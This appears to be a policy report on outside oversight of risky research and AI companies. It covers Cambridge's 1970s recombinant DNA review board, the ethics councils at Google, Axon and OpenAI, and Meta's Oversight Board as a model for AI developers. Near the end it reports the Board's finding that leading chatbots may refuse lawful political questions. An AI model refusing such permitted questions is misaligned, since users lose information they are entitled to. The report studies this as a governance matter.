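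- They had to try to detect bacteria escaping into workers' bodies.
- They had to investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city.

The ordinance also created a city biohazards committee to inspect laboratories, review research proposals and receive reports of violations from staff. An institution that broke the rules could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close its laboratory. The council had turned the residents' panel's advice into duties that a public official could enforce.

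Under another provision, if NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level than it had required in June 1976, the city's committee had to approve the experiment before anyone in Cambridge could do it. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Many researchers who used the strain no longer had to send NIH the details of their work and only had to notify their local biosafety committee.

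An equivalent provision for AI would require a developer to get an outside committee's consent before weakening a safeguard it had promised. The developer could still tighten its rules at any time.

### Whether lay people can judge technical risk

Many scientists doubted that the public should decide such questions. Sidney Udenfriend, a member of NIH's advisory committee on this research, warned of "brush fires" if communities became involved. *Who Decides Who Decides?*, a contribution to the 1977 debate, raised the concern that a university would set a precedent by giving up its exclusive right to make such decisions. The American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christian scientists, reported a feeling that "the people" could not decide complex issues rationally, and thought the heated street-corner arguments of 1976 and 1977 tended to support it.

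The public hearings give some support to this view. Vellucci said he wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" of safety, which no experiment can offer. But the review board, from the same city in the same year, reached a measured decision. Its members had time, access to documents, and witnesses who contradicted one another, and they did not have to answer in front of a crowd.

Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that two scientists who disagreed about the research both praised the result. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said that the board had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research and chaired Harvard's department of biochemistry and molecular biology, was also impressed.

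Meselson's one reservation was about having to use weakened bacteria at P3. He thought the board's rules would be safe even for P4 experiments, and he did not believe that any of the 12 other NIH-funded sites had to use that strain at P3. Hayes replied that the board expected some P4 experiments to move down to P3 laboratories, and that the precaution would cause researchers little trouble. The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study, and its additional safety measures came from other groups' reports. This shows that its members could choose sensibly among experts' proposals, but not that they could devise technical safeguards themselves.

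Cambridge Day found no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. This supports the decision to allow the research, but it doesn't establish that Cambridge needed stricter rules, since places with looser ones also avoided disaster.

The board also missed the risk of bioterrorism. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, later said that the debate had ignored it and dealt almost entirely with accidents. A panel that relies on witnesses can easily miss a danger that none of them raises. The board's narrow remit contributed to the omission by directing attention to laboratories and containment. An AI company that asked a lay panel only about accidents could get careful advice and still overlook deliberate misuse.

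The favourable accounts should also be discounted somewhat. Krimsky had served on the board he was judging. Park and Thacher wrote for the magazine of Science for the People, whose members had testified. Even they doubted that other cities could rely on the same method, since it depended on an official willing to choose independent people. They also credited the scientists and technicians who had challenged Harvard and MIT, because without them the board would have had little to set against the universities' assurances. Cambridge Day adds that the research's supporters had better data and a more polished presentation. A lay panel can't always tell how much it is being persuaded by the data and how much by the presentation.

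The Cambridge panel shows that lay people can judge technical risk, although one panel cannot establish how well they do so in general. Its members worked for about 100 hours, had help from rival experts, and were not outnumbered by specialists with votes. An unaffiliated member who attends a 20-person review board a few times a year has none of those advantages.

### Ethics review for AI research

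IRBs miss many AI risks because their job is to protect study participants. A team that trains a model on existing text may have no participants, even if the model could later harm a great many people.

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to examine the wider ethical and social effects of AI research. A panel of academics from across the university gives researchers feedback on their projects while they are seeking a grant (*ESR*, 2021). By tying the review to funding, Stanford gives researchers a reason to take part while they can still change their plans. The organisers were considering extending it to other fields, such as bioengineering and sustainability.

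Stanford's panel includes people from outside the researchers' field, but they work at the same university. It is not required to include anyone equivalent to an IRB's unaffiliated member or a biosafety committee's members from the surrounding community. Its reviewers may well know more about ethics or society than an ordinary lay member would, but they are less likely to be independent of Stanford.

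Researchers comply with the review largely because their funding depends on it, as with NIH's rules. A frontier developer mostly pays for research from its own revenue and investors' money, so no outside grant-maker can insist on a review. The closest equivalent to a grant may be permission to use large amounts of computing power for a training run, which a company could make conditional on a committee's approval. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the nearest body in that company's framework, has no power to block a training run in this way. Google, Axon and OpenAI have set up ethics councils with outside members, but these were only advisory.

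AI conferences have tried reviewing the ethics of research later, when researchers submit a finished paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, accepted several papers on condition that their authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023, the organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers flagged for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), which gives these figures, notes that earlier studies looked at single rounds of review or at ethical practice more broadly, and did not examine whether ethics reviews shape research. Refusing to publish a paper does not undo the work behind it, and a company that never submits its research to a conference avoids the review altogether.

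### Delay, box-ticking and dependence

The Cambridge board had two months to report and took more than four. The council extended the original three-month moratorium by another three months, with the agreement of university scientists, and then by 30 days, so it lasted about seven months in total. The moratorium delayed work at MIT, which had some P3 laboratories ready by January 1977, but not at Harvard, whose new laboratories would not open until May or June.

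Such a wait could set back an AI company with a close rival, but much of the delay in Cambridge came from having no rules and no committee when the dispute began. The city had both by the time private companies wanted to open laboratories there in the 1980s. The biotechnology company Biogen opened its first American site in Cambridge in 1983, and 130 biotech companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says its oversight was part of the appeal for Biogen. His position gives him an obvious reason to think so, and the companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but their arrival at least shows that firm local rules did not drive the industry away.

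A committee can also save time by concentrating on the most dangerous work. NIH requires approval from both its director and the local committee before certain experiments begin, while other experiments need much less scrutiny. At an AI developer, the committee would fully review a model near a dangerous threshold but receive only a short notice of a minor update.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Applicants soon learn what a form requires. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funding bodies tend to ask about "public benefit" and "societal needs", which gives researchers little incentive to mention harm. Stanford's panel improves on a form because people read the proposal and respond to it. Cambridge went further and gave its committee facts that an inspector could check, such as whether a laboratory had trained its staff or used the required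 bacteria. A committee at an AI company would similarly need to see test results and records of safeguards as well as the developers' account of the risks.

The host institution's influence over its committee remains a problem even when the outside members are capable and the reviews are thorough. For example, a vice-president who appoints the members can quietly decline to reappoint a difficult one. The 1977 ordinance limited this influence by requiring a public body to approve the community member on each institution's committee. An AI company could give an outside organisation a similar right of approval, but it would first have to decide which community the member should represent, because the people a model could harm may live far from the company.

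## Advisory ethics councils at Google, Axon and OpenAI

Google, OpenAI and Axon, an American company that sells equipment to police forces, have each appointed a council of outside experts to advise on the ethics of their AI products. Each company chose its council's members and could reject their advice. Google closed its council before the first meeting. Axon followed its council's advice on face recognition but not on armed drones, and most of the members resigned. OpenAI's council opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The company initially continued with the plan but shelved it about two months later.

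### Google's council of 2019

In 2018 Google adopted AI principles after thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which helped the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would discuss difficult questions arising under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, and intended to publish a summary of the discussions.

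The council had eight members. Five were academics: Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; Joanna Bryson and De Kai, both computer scientists; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

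More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition that called for James's removal and accused her of opposing the rights of transgender people and immigrants. Some also objected to Gibbens because the dispute over military drones was still recent. Acquisti withdrew, saying on Twitter that the council was not the right forum for him. Floridi stayed but publicly called James's appointment a grave error. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

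*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, attributes the resistance to the choice of controversial members. Google picked all eight members without consulting its staff, so it learned how strongly employees objected only after publishing the names. A separate committee with time to vet candidates and hear objections might have found the problem earlier. Careful selection matters most for the first appointments, because a new council has no record of useful work to offset a bad start.

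Better vetting would not have made the council's powers any clearer. Google had not specified which decisions it would bring to the members, whether it would respond to their advice, or what would happen if they disagreed with one another. People who thought James a poor choice could not judge how much harm or good she could do in the post, and the argument was about whether Google should honour her with a seat.

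Google also had no agreed view of whom the members represented. It had promised diverse perspectives but had also said publicly that members would speak only for themselves. If James was there to add a perspective, she represented American conservatives, who also use Google's products. If she spoke only for herself, Google had judged her a good adviser on AI ethics, although she had no background in the subject. Neither explanation addressed the petitioners' further objection that her views threatened some of the people biased AI systems were most likely to harm. Cambridge's city manager had avoided much of this trouble in 1976 by choosing only residents with no side in the dispute and explaining why.

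### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and many police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in April 2018 with specialists in computing, law, policing and civil liberties. The company's directors appointed the first members. Axon covered their travel costs and paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended, or $15,000 for a member who attended both of the year's formal meetings. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings, did research and drafted the reports.

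In June 2019 the board published its first report, on face recognition. It concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. A false match could lead an armed officer to treat a stranger as a wanted criminal. The board recommended that Axon not sell the feature, and the company publicly agreed.

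This is the clearest case of any of the three companies following a council's advice against a product. The board advised on whether to sell the product at all and published its advice with reasons, and Axon gave up a feature that a competitor could still offer. Axon may have given up little, because it did not yet have a finished product to withdraw and could have faced lawsuits over false matches. It had also promised only to hold back for the time being. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025, when the board that had advised against it no longer existed.

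### The Taser drone and the resignations

Axon later asked the board about a small pilot in which police would use a Taser-equipped drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Knowing that the company might proceed anyway, members also described the controls they would expect and began work on a public report.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, which could fly at an attacker and would work with a network of surveillance cameras. The board had just rejected a much narrower use of the drones, and Axon had overridden that advice. Axon had not consulted the board on the school plan, as Schuett and colleagues point out. Some members heard about the announcement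 shortly beforehand and urged the company to hold back.

On 5 June, three days after the announcement, Axon said it was pausing the project. The next day, nine board members announced their resignations in a joint statement, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at 11, although 12 people had taken part in the vote a few weeks earlier. Either way, too few members remained for the board to continue.

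Smith announced the pause before the joint statement came out, but he already knew that members were leaving and expressed regret about it in his announcement. He was also facing a public outcry over the idea of armed drones in schools. The resignations probably added to the pressure, since it is hard to defend a weapon as ethical when most of the company's ethics advisers have quit over it. Nobody can tell whether the outcry alone would have led to the pause.

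Resignation worked at Axon partly because nine members left together. At Google, Acquisti's departure left seven members in place, and the staff petition did more to end the council. Even a mass resignation works only once, however. The nine lost their access to Axon's plans and their vote on its later proposals, and they could no longer threaten to leave. Axon was free to return to drones, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones for tactical police and military teams.

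Axon also designed the board's successor itself. In late 2022 it announced an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on only some of its products and pays particular attention to racial equity, according to Schuett and colleagues. That focus has some merit, since racial equity had been central to the objections to face recognition. But a council that reviews only some products can miss an important one, and Axon had already shown that it might announce a weapon without asking its advisers.

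### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI began consulting experts on mental health and young people informally in 2025. That year the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a council that would help define well-being, set priorities and design safeguards. The council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make".

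OpenAI formally introduced the council on 14 October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, its eight members came from psychology, psychiatry, child development and the study of how people use computers. They included David Bickham, who researches young people's use of social media at Boston Children's Hospital; Munmun De Choudhury, who uses computing to study mental health at Georgia Tech; and Robert Ross, a paediatrician who had run a large health charity. All were credentialed experts, and OpenAI gave no seat to anyone chosen for their experience of the product, such as a parent or a teenage user.

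OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on topics such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive conversations. The company did not announce terms of office, fees, grounds for dismissal or any right for members to publish their advice. The same page later listed six members instead of eight. Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist and one of the founding members no longer listed, has gone to work for OpenAI. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), also from OpenAI, gives her title as head of mental health and well-being product policy. She may have more influence over ChatGPT in that job than she had as an adviser, but the council lost an independent voice. Her move also shows why outsiders worry about capture, since an adviser who might want a job later has a reason to stay on good terms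 with the company.

OpenAI says it consulted individual council members before releasing parental controls, asking which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. It says their comments affected the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) said that council members had also helped with a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support. In both cases, the experts were improving a safeguard that OpenAI wanted to build.

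### The dispute over adult mode

Within hours of the council's introduction, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI scheduled this "adult mode" for December 2025, then postponed it to early 2026.

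In January 2026, council members met company representatives and learned that OpenAI was going ahead with its plan to allow X-rated talk despite their strong reservations. *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, describes the members as unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find a way to access the sexual content. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

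The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the meeting. The Decoder's summary mentions a unanimous vote, but the Journal reported only unanimous opposition, so there may not have been a formal vote. The council published no advice on the plan, but Axon's board held a recorded vote and was preparing a report when it broke up.

Evidence supported the members' worry about children. OpenAI planned to keep minors out with software that guesses a user's age from their behaviour, but at one point this software classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have let in about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. OpenAI replied that its software did about as well as others in the industry and would never be foolproof. It also planned to allow only text, to keep blocking scenarios involving children or a lack of consent, and to monitor long-term effects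 on users.

Altman defended adult mode by arguing that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", and some employees thought a ban on erotica relied on the same reasoning that had once kept gay and lesbian subjects taboo. The council's specialists could explain how people become attached to a chatbot, but how much risk adults may choose to run is partly a question of values, on which a psychologist has no special authority.

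OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode in early March, saying other products had priority, but it still planned to release the feature eventually. On 26 March it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic content, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported.

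The council got the result it wanted, but it was one of several influences. AFP mentions objections from employees and investors but not from the council. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers but suggests that investors may have been decisive, because they saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and that same week it shut down Sora, its video app, as it cut back on side projects.

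The timing also suggests that the council does not deserve most of the credit. OpenAI heard its unanimous objection in January but kept the plan for another two months. The warning may have carried more weight in March, after it had leaked and investors could read it in the Journal. Still, the research OpenAI promised addresses the members' concern about dependence, which suggests that their argument had some effect on the reasons the company gave.

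### Five design choices, tried out on Axon

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier break the design of an ethics board into five choices. The table lists the main options and what Axon chose.

| Choice | Main options | Axon's board |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise directors, review releases, help assess risks, check risk management, interpret principles, hear whistleblowers | Advised on AI products and uses that Axon brought to it |
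| Legal structure | A separate legal entity, or a body inside the company | Outside experts, supported by a university centre |
| Membership | Who appoints and removes members, how many serve, for how long and for what pay | Directors appointed the first members; about a dozen served part-time |
| Decision rules | How members vote, who can call a meeting, whether the company must obey | Members voted, but Axon could refuse the result |
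| Resources | Money, information and outside expertise | Axon paid the fees and controlled what members saw |

Axon's board would probably not have had more influence with different members. Two-thirds of the board voted against a product that the chief executive wanted, even though the company had picked them. Fear of losing their fees doesn't seem to have held them back either, since nine members gave theirs up. Paying the board through a trust funded several years in advance would have made it more secure, but Axon could ignore the vote without cutting off the fees.

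The board's legal structure might have mattered if it had supported an enforceable right. A contract between Axon and a separate board could have obliged the company to follow certain decisions, but courts usually make a company that breaks a contract pay compensation and seldom force it to do what it promised. A power written into the company's charter, or attached to a special class of shares, is easier to enforce. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses such shares to elect directors. Axon could have overruled an internal committee more easily, though insiders can have influence in other ways. According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes.

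A binding vote would have made the biggest difference, because it would have ended the pilot in May. The required majority would also have mattered, since eight votes out of 12 meet a simple-majority or two-thirds threshold but not a three-quarters one. Even a binding vote on the pilot might not have covered the school drone, because Smith could have called it a different product and announced only that Axon would develop it. To prevent the June announcement, the board would have needed authority over any armed drone before Axon publicly committed to it.

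A weaker change to the board's responsibilities might have worked nearly as well. If Axon had been required to bring every new weapon to the board and wait a month for its published advice before announcing anything, Smith would still have made the final decision, but he could not have announced the school drone nine days after the shooting, while the country was still in shock. He would also have had to argue against a public report. A company is more likely to accept a rule like this than a veto.

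A veto also has drawbacks. Four members supported the pilot, and a Taser fired from a drone could save the life of someone an officer would otherwise shoot. If the board had been wrong, a binding vote would have blocked a useful invention, and nobody outside Axon could have reversed it. Smith might also have refused to create a board with a veto in 2018, and Axon might then have put face recognition on its cameras much sooner.

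The same exercise suggests a different remedy at OpenAI. Schuett and colleagues argue that an ethics board can reduce risk more easily if it can communicate directly with the board of directors, ideally with a committee responsible for risk. OpenAI's directors have such a committee, but the company announced no link between it and the well-being council. In January the council's members took their objections to representatives of management, which had already made its decision. If the members had had the right to take their objections to the directors, they would have reached people who could overrule Altman.

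### Respectability and restraint

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical principles mainly for public relations, and they make the same charge against advisory councils. They argue that the company benefits from the council members' reputations while still doing as it pleases. OpenAI's conduct in October 2025 fits this charge well, since it introduced eight experts on healthy use of AI on the same day it announced erotic chat. Google's council had no power to restrain anyone.

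Axon's decision on face recognition is the best evidence that advisers can influence a company, and the changes to OpenAI's parental controls add a little more. The companies seem most willing to listen when advice helps them build something they already want, or when a product is still far from sale. Once a chief executive has publicly promised a product, advisers who object to it are asking him to back down. Smith and Altman both eventually did, but only after others had joined the advisers in objecting.

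Councils also give their members a way to embarrass the company. Eight members of Axon's board voted against its drone pilot, and the public learned of their opposition. Without the board, Axon could have pursued or dropped the pilot without that publicity. A company that seeks the approval of respected people risks their public criticism. This risk is a real restraint if members can speak freely and don't depend on the company for their careers, but a weak one if they must keep meetings secret, because the public then learns their views only through leaks.

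Both sides of this argument rely on a biased sample, because companies publicise the advice they accepted and reporters look for the advice they refused. Advice that quietly stopped a bad idea early would appear in neither set of stories. OpenAI continues to set up such groups, including one announced in September 2026 in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* to guide how it reviews and communicates mathematical results. If companies published each formal recommendation with their reply, leaving out only what was truly dangerous or confidential, outsiders could count how often advice on a product changed the decision. The council would not need a veto for this, but it would need the right to publish if the company did not.

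## Meta's Oversight Board and proposals to copy it for AI

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets an outside body called the Oversight Board decide whether particular posts stay up or come down. Meta has committed to following these decisions, even when its chief executive disagrees. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must respond to but can reject. In 2026, several Board members urged AI companies to accept similar oversight.

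*Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, by the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), traces the Board to 2018, when Facebook faced privacy scandals and allegations of involvement in electoral interference and human rights abuses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted a "supreme court" for hard decisions about content. Facebook finalised the Board's charter in September 2019, according to Space Mart's *Zuckerberg* (2019).

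### How the Board works

Meta pays for the Board through an independent trust created under Delaware law. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back money it has put in, but it can decline to add more. The Board has nearly two dozen members from different countries and professions, according to *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*.

Facebook chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other founding members jointly with them. Under the charter, the Board now selects new members and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case.

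A user who disagrees with how Meta handled a post must first appeal to Meta and can then appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases to the Board. A committee of Board members selects a small number of cases, favouring difficult ones that affect many people. A panel of five then checks Meta's decision against the company's rules and international human rights law. A majority of the whole Board must approve the panel's draft before publication.

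Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The ruling covers only that post, but if Meta finds identical posts in a similar context, it considers whether it can feasibly treat them the same way. When the board makes a policy recommendation, Meta only has to reply publicly, normally within 60 days.

Even the binding rulings depend on Meta's promise to obey them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes the Board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator", with no formal legal authority. Board member Julie Owono says in the Oversight Board's *Board Member Spotlight* that Meta has complied with the Board's decisions. Openly defying a ruling would embarrass Meta, because the ruling and Meta's promise are both public.

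### A faked video of a Scottish politician

A case from September 2026 shows how the two kinds of power work together. A Facebook video used AI to imitate a Scottish politician's face and voice, with a made-up remark about refugees. Meta left it up, arguing that the video did not directly interfere with voting and that none of its "trusted partners", outside organisations that flag harmful posts, had reported it. Meta also had not labelled the video as AI-generated, because the uploader had not disclosed that it was.

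The Board overruled Meta. It found that the video broke Meta's hate speech rules and that Meta should also have labelled it clearly as AI-generated. Meta then said it would remove the video, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026).

The Board decided a second case at the same time, about a Muslim women's activist who had discussed menstrual health in a television interview. Someone had altered the footage to ridicule her. Meta had automatically closed the complaint about the video and the appeal that followed. The Board ordered Meta to remove this video too.

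Drawing on both cases, the Board called Meta's rules fundamentally inadequate for the spread of AI-generated content. It recommended that Meta broaden its rules on manipulated images and use signs of AI manipulation to decide which complaints to handle first. These changes could affect far more people than the removal of two videos, but Meta had 60 days to reply and was free to reject them. The removals came only after the Scottish politician had described the distress the fake caused.

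### What the adoption figures measure

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Two Board members, Kenji Yoshino, a law professor at New York University, and Ronaldo Lemos, reported these figures that month in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026).

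The 75% figure is hard to interpret because it includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part. If the Board had made 300 recommendations, and Meta had adopted 150 fully and 75 in part, the figure would still be 75%, even though Meta had fully adopted only half. A partial adoption might also leave out the most important element. For example, if a recommendation asked Meta to review complaints about AI fakes sooner and to change its rules on manipulated images, Meta could do only the first, and the Board could still count the recommendation as adopted in part.

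Meta tracks its own responses to the board's recommendations. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company said it had answered 326 recommendations by December 2025, a count that includes refusals. Meta also decides when it has done enough to call a recommendation "complete". In an appendix to the same report, it closed a recommendation about data on account restrictions because it considered its existing and planned reports to regulators sufficient.

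Neither count is independent, since a high figure makes Meta look responsive and the Board look effective. An outside researcher would need to check what Meta changed after each recommendation, record full and partial adoption separately, and find out whether Meta had already planned the change. The researcher would also have to judge how important each recommendation was, because a clearer notice to users and a new rule for a whole continent each count as one.

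It is easier to verify that Meta has followed the binding decisions, since anyone can see whether it restored or removed a post. But the Board has averaged only about 40 of these a year, for platforms with billions of users. It can correct individual mistakes and publish reasons that Meta's staff may apply to other cases, though any wider effect depends mostly on the recommendations.

### Changes to Meta's rules and the Board's budget

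In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end independent fact-checking in the United States and rely instead on Community Notes, which users write. It also relaxed its rules on hateful content. Members of the Board wrote in Tech Policy Press that Zuckerberg had scaled back moderation on subjects including immigration and transgender identity. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but it had no power to block them.

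Meta can thus weaken the Board's binding decisions without disobeying any of them. The Board applies Meta's rules, so when Meta permits more hostile posts, the Board has fewer grounds for removing them. The Board also applies international human rights law, which Meta can't rewrite, but it can't use a ruling on one post to restore a repealed policy. It still gives advice, and in September 2026 it warned about the risks of replacing independent fact-checkers as Meta prepared to test Community Notes in 16 South American countries, according to a German news report, *Meta* (2026). The Board also thought Community Notes could benefit free expression.

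In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had also significantly cut the Board's funding that year, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. Staff expected another round of redundancies. One option under discussion was for the Board to separate from Meta, after which the trust would create a body to do similar work for other technology companies. Tech Brew (2026) linked the news to Meta's wider retreat from content moderation over the previous year.

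On 28 May Meta put more money into the trust to keep the Board running through 2028. Neither side disclosed the amount, according to Particle.news' *Meta Provides Extra Funding to Oversight Board to Secure Operations Through 2028* (2026). Platformer put it at $13 million, according to techyes' *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which added that Meta might still end its support after that. Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had transferred only part of the money for 2028 while talks about the Board's future continued.

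There is no evidence that Meta cut the budget in retaliation for a particular ruling. But a body that must ask for more money every few years has a reason to avoid antagonising its funder, even if the funder cannot take back earlier payments. An irrevocable trust gives lasting protection only if the company pays in enough at the start or accepts an enforceable duty to keep paying.

### The proposals for AI companies

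The idea of copying the Board for AI is several years old. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who helped design the Board, outlined a review board for the AI industry in GovAI's *On the Design of Facebook's Oversight Board*. The 2026 proposals came from people who had since served on the Board and seen what happened when Meta disagreed with them.

Yoshino and Lemos were responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for both legislation and self-governance by the industry. They agree that legislation is necessary but expect it to lag behind the technology, since by the time lawmakers have dealt with one generation of products, companies are selling the next. They therefore want each frontier developer to consider an independent body that would take specific decisions and publish its reasons. Its design would have these features:

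- The overseers come from different regions and cultures, and the body controls its own membership.
- Members serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody can remove them except for cause, such as misconduct.
- The company funds the body irrevocably.
- The body applies standards that the company can't change for convenience. These could be human rights law, or a charter or other rules that the company committed itself to beforehand.
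- The body has a defined remit and a duty to act within it.
- Everyone knows in advance which decisions bind the company and which are only advice, and the company responds publicly to both.

Suzanne Nossel (2026), another member of the Board, also drew on her experience there to assess what AI oversight would need, in the Just Security article *Tying Tech to the Mast*. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens so that he could not act on a temptation he had foreseen. Binding decisions serve the same purpose for a company, which agrees to obey them when no product is at stake and remains bound when a competitor is about to release a better model. Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's complaint that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no means of enforcement.

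Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil society organisation, once led responsible AI strategy at Meta. She argues that outside testers who find a problem can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A binding decision would be one such tool, because the company would have to act on the finding.

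Owono, writing in Just Security, proposed dividing the work among oversight boards, civil society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. This would make it harder for a company to silence its critics by cutting one budget, and the public would depend less on a single board's judgement.

Yoshino, Lemos, Nossel and Owono all belong to the Oversight Board, whose model they defend. The Board may lose its only funder after 2028 and has looked for work with AI companies, so it would benefit if those companies accepted the argument. Yoshino and Lemos disclose their membership and call the Board "a work in progress". They cite its adoption figures to support their case but don't mention the dispute over its budget, which is the best evidence for their demand for secure funding.

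### From posts to models

Most of the Board's cases concern a single post, which its members can read and the public can usually see. If Meta wrongly removed the post, it can restore it. A frontier developer makes far fewer major decisions about training and release, and it makes them in private, using evidence that few people can interpret. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo an attack someone has already carried out with the model's help. If it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies.

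Some features of the Board would survive this difference almost unchanged, while others would need substantial redesign:

| Feature at Meta | What a developer would need |
|---|---|
| Fixed terms and removal only for cause | The same |
| An irrevocable trust | The same, with several years' money paid in before the first case |
| A public reply to recommendations within 60 days | The same, but faster when a release is close |
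| Published reasons | Reasons that omit dangerous details, with limits on what the company can redact |
| Users bring most cases | A duty on the company to refer specified decisions, because outsiders would not know about them |
| The Board usually reviews what Meta has already done | Review before release, while the company waits |
| Members can read the disputed post | Access to test results and staff, and technical advisers who don't work for the company |

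Waiting for the board's decision is the hardest condition for a company to accept. The Oversight Board took more than three months to decide its best-known case, the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021. It upheld the original suspension but told Facebook to replace the indefinite ban with a defined penalty. The ruling still mattered after the delay because Trump had stayed suspended throughout. A board that spent three months reviewing an AI model already on sale might reach the right answer only after the harm had occurred.

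OpenAI's partial pause of work on its Astra model in August 2026 is a more realistic test case. OpenAI decided for itself whether its framework allowed the rest of the work to continue. An outside board could have decided that one question instead. The board would have needed the evidence on Astra's capabilities, details of the safeguards and advice from security specialists. Development would have stayed paused until the board ruled.

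The board would also have needed a rule about which version of the framework applied, since OpenAI was planning to revise it. Otherwise, a developer that lost the argument could rewrite the standard before the case ended, much as Meta can change its content policies. The board could apply the version in force when the company obtained its test results, and apply later versions only to future models. Human rights law would help little here because it does not specify how well a company must protect a model from theft.

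Binding authority over a single question is narrower than a general veto over research. It would leave the company free to choose its products and fix urgent faults without permission. But the board could only make recommendations about unforeseen dangers outside the framework. The arrangement would also put considerable pressure on a small group. Wrongly approving a model might have irreversible results, and wrongly refusing one could cost the company billions of dollars. A board that decides only a few such cases a year would build up precedents slowly and have little chance to learn from small mistakes.

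Complaints about a model's behavior are closer to the Board's present work. The Board prompted ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta, for a report on how they might restrict users' free expression, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. If a chatbot refuses a lawful question about politics, the user can save the answer and appeal, and outsiders can often repeat the test. Preventing the same refusal is more complicated than restoring a post, because the developer usually has to change the model's instructions or training, which may affect many other answers. A ruling on one conversation would therefore work more like a policy recommendation.

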